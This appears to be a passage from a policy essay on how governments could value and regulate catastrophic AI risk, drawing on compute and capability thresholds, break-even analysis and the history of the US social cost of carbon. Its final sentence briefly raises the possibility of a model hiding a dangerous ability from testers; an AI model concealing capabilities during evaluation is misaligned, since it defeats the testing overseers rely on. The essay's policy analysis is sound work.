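*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of threshold that could trigger safety requirements. A compute threshold depends on how much computation was used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing.

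Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it to pick out models for closer study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends this use. If a developer only has to register a model that exceeds the threshold, a mistake does little harm and the government learns more about the most powerful systems. But the paper concedes that restricting how companies may use a model would require careful cost-benefit analysis.

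Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds to decide on safety measures, because estimates of risk are still too unreliable. But they would use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. Setting risk thresholds means deciding how much harm is acceptable in return for AI's benefits, how much companies should spend on safety, and how to treat uncertainty. Anyone producing an official valuation would have to settle the same questions.

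Thresholds therefore still require a value judgment, but officials have to make it less often. An agency that values each rule separately can reconsider the probability of catastrophe every time. Once a regulator has set a capability threshold, the remaining question is whether a model has crossed it, which testers can often answer. This makes policy steadier if the threshold is public and hard to change. The US threshold of 10^26 operations lasted 15 months because it depended on an executive order, and the 2026 threshold is classified, so the government could change it without the public knowing.

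### An expert body

Supporters of the SCC hoped to protect it by making revisions more routine. Pizer and colleagues (2014), in *Using and improving the social cost of carbon*, proposed a formal process of regular review. Aldy and colleagues later suggested periodic peer review through the National Academies, which they expected would make the figure harder for a future administration to undercut.

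The events of 2025 count against this hope. Outside experts had reviewed EPA's estimates, but the next administration abandoned them. Peer review makes it harder to replace a good estimate with a bad one, because the government has to respond to the experts' reasoning. It gives much less protection when the government would rather have no estimate.

Congress could create an independent body with its own budget and a duty to publish estimates of AI risk. Executive orders have twice abolished the working group on carbon, but a president could not abolish this body that way. Agencies could still ignore its estimates unless the law also required them to respond, and the body would have as little evidence as any other forecaster.

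### Break-even analysis

An agency can avoid choosing an official probability by calculating how large a reduction in risk would justify a rule's cost. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends this kind of break-even analysis for important benefits that agencies cannot quantify. A 2023 draft revision suggested using it when analysts know roughly how bad a catastrophe would be but not how much a rule would reduce its probability.

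The table applies the method to the death of all 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, before discounting. The last two columns show how much of the total risk a rule would have to remove if the chance of extinction within ten years were 5 percent or 0.0014 percent, the highest and lowest estimates compared earlier.

| Cost of the rule | Reduction in risk needed | Share of a 5% risk | Share of a 0.0014% risk |
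|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 3.4 million | 0.0006% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 1 in 340,000 | 0.006% | 21% |
| $290 billion (1% of GDP) | 1 in 12,000 | 0.17% | More than all of it |

Even on the lowest estimate, the $1 billion rule is worth supporting if it would remove a fiftieth of the risk. The $290 billion rule is not worth supporting on that estimate, however well it works, but on the highest estimate it is worth supporting if it removes even a six-hundredth of the risk. Break-even analysis therefore shows which rules the dispute about probability matters for.

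The weakness of break-even analysis is that people are bad at judging whether a rule would lower a risk by 1 in 3.4 million, and almost any cheap rule can seem to pass such a low bar. The rule's costs are uncertain too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" because it would slow technology with extraordinary benefits. An agency that omitted those lost benefits would set the break-even point too low. Even so, an official using this method would have to reveal the belief behind the decision, and a later administration could not change the result simply by issuing a new official probability.

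### Prices derived from a target

Some economists want to replace estimates of harm with a price derived from a political target. In *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal* (2022), Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues propose pricing carbon at the cost of keeping warming well below 2°C. They argue that the usual models cannot properly account for extreme risks of unknown probability, whereas governments have already agreed on how much warming is tolerable. Britain uses the same method to price carbon, based on its own climate target.

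Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues would estimate these costs over the next decade or so, for which information about technology is better. Noah Kaufman and four co-authors had similarly proposed in 2020 to calculate prices only for the near term and revise them later, so that today's price would depend less on guesses about technology in 2050.

Aldy and colleagues reply that basing the price on an emissions target makes it more political. The first Trump administration had no emissions target, so its price "would have been zero." They also doubt that a target-based price is easier to estimate. A 2019 UN report gave carbon prices from $135 to $5,500 a ton for limiting warming to 1.5°C. Britain has used target-based prices since 2009, and its analysts lowered the price by assuming that the country would buy emissions cuts from abroad after 2030. Aldy and colleagues also think the method would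 have trouble in US courts, because a price based on the cost of cutting emissions does not measure the benefits that agencies have to consider.

The legal objection remains strong, but the political one has lost some of its force since 2025, because an estimate of harm proved just as easy to discard. Britain's experience suggests that a statutory target can be fairly steady. Parliament legislated an emissions target in 2008, and governments of different parties have continued to use prices based on such targets.

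For AI, the equivalent would be a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, which the government would try to stay below as cheaply as possible. A legislature could then debate how much risk people should bear without first agreeing on a dollar value for extinction. But while Britain can check its progress by measuring its emissions each year, no one can measure whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below 1 in 10,000, so officials could claim to have met the target by choosing a lower estimate.

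### The case for publishing a figure

The carbon history can also support the case for publishing an official valuation. Because the government published its figures and methods, auditors could show that counting only domestic harm accounted for the whole fall from $50 to $7. Critics at the Heritage Foundation could rerun the models behind the $190 figure and find out how much of it depended on damage after 2150. An unpublished judgment that carbon "matters a lot" or "matters little" would have been just as political and much harder to examine.

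By contrast, the administration finished its AI testing program in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner lists basic questions that remained open in October, including which models the program covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter calls the result a "shadow AI policy" that operates company by company without clear rules. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify their restrictions to the public applies at least as strongly to this program as to a published probability.

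A figure also gives courts something to review. In the methane case, a judge could compare the old value with the new one and ask why it had changed.

Finally, a published figure makes it harder to count a harm as zero. AI's benefits often appear in company revenues and productivity statistics, but the risk of catastrophe appears in neither. An agency that adds up only what it can easily price will therefore tend to favor faster development. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that even Cass Sunstein, a leading advocate of cost-benefit analysis who ran OIRA under President Obama, makes an exception when the probability of a potential catastrophe is unknown. In that case, he thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense."

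One serious reply is that a figure can make a weak guess look authoritative, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Another is that a very low figure may do more harm than none. If an agency adopted the chance of 1 in 700,000 a year and cited an expert for it, a court might defer to that choice, and the agency could then use the official calculation to reject every expensive safety rule.

These replies are good reasons not to let a single figure decide policy, but weaker reasons to keep the inputs secret. An agency could publish the range of probabilities, the value it gives to a life and the break-even point for each rule, while a statute or capability threshold determined what companies had to do. Officials would still disagree about the risk, but outsiders could see where they disagreed.

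### Waiting for the official figure to rise

Someone who thinks AI risk is too speculative to act on now might propose waiting until the official estimate of harm is large enough. This would work only if the estimate followed the evidence, and did so in time to act.

Suppose Congress had passed a climate law in 2010 that applied whenever the official SCC was above $40. The table gives values for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars, using the 3 percent discount rate up to 2021.

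| Year | Official figure | Would the law apply? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $32 | No | – |
| 2013 | $53 | Yes | Newer models |
| 2017 | $7 | No | Only domestic harm counted |
| 2021 | $51 | Yes | Global harm counted again |
| 2023 | $190 (EPA only) | Yes | Lower discount rate and newer models |
| 2025 | None | No | Estimates withdrawn |

The law would have switched on, off, on and off again, and only the first change would have followed new research. A trigger of $100 would have worked no better. EPA's figure passed that level in December 2023 and lost its official standing in January 2025, which would have left about 13 months to act. The government-wide figure never reached $100.

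Both times the official figure fell, the published evidence was moving in the opposite direction. Economists' estimates of the SCC more than quadrupled in the decade before 2023, which included the 2017 cut. A later study led by Frances Moore at the University of California, Davis, put the SCC at just over $280, according to Science Daily. In September 2025, months after the government had stopped pricing emissions, a comment published by Harvard's Salata Institute (2025) described growing evidence of climate damage.

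Even when officials wanted to follow the research, they were slow. Ten years passed between the 2013 update of the models and EPA's next one. A delay that long does harm in climate policy, but most climate damage builds up gradually, and later cuts in emissions still help. An AI catastrophe could happen suddenly, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

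A trigger based on an official estimate would also give a government that did not want to act a reason to keep the estimate low. Koessler and colleagues raise the same concern about companies that estimate their own risks. A better trigger would be an event that people outside the government can observe, such as a model passing a published test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks unaided. The response to Mythos suggests that governments can react quickly to a demonstrated ability, since the new executive order came less than three months after Anthropic announced the model. But such a trigger is only useful if the model has not hidden the ability from testers and there is still time to respond once they find it.
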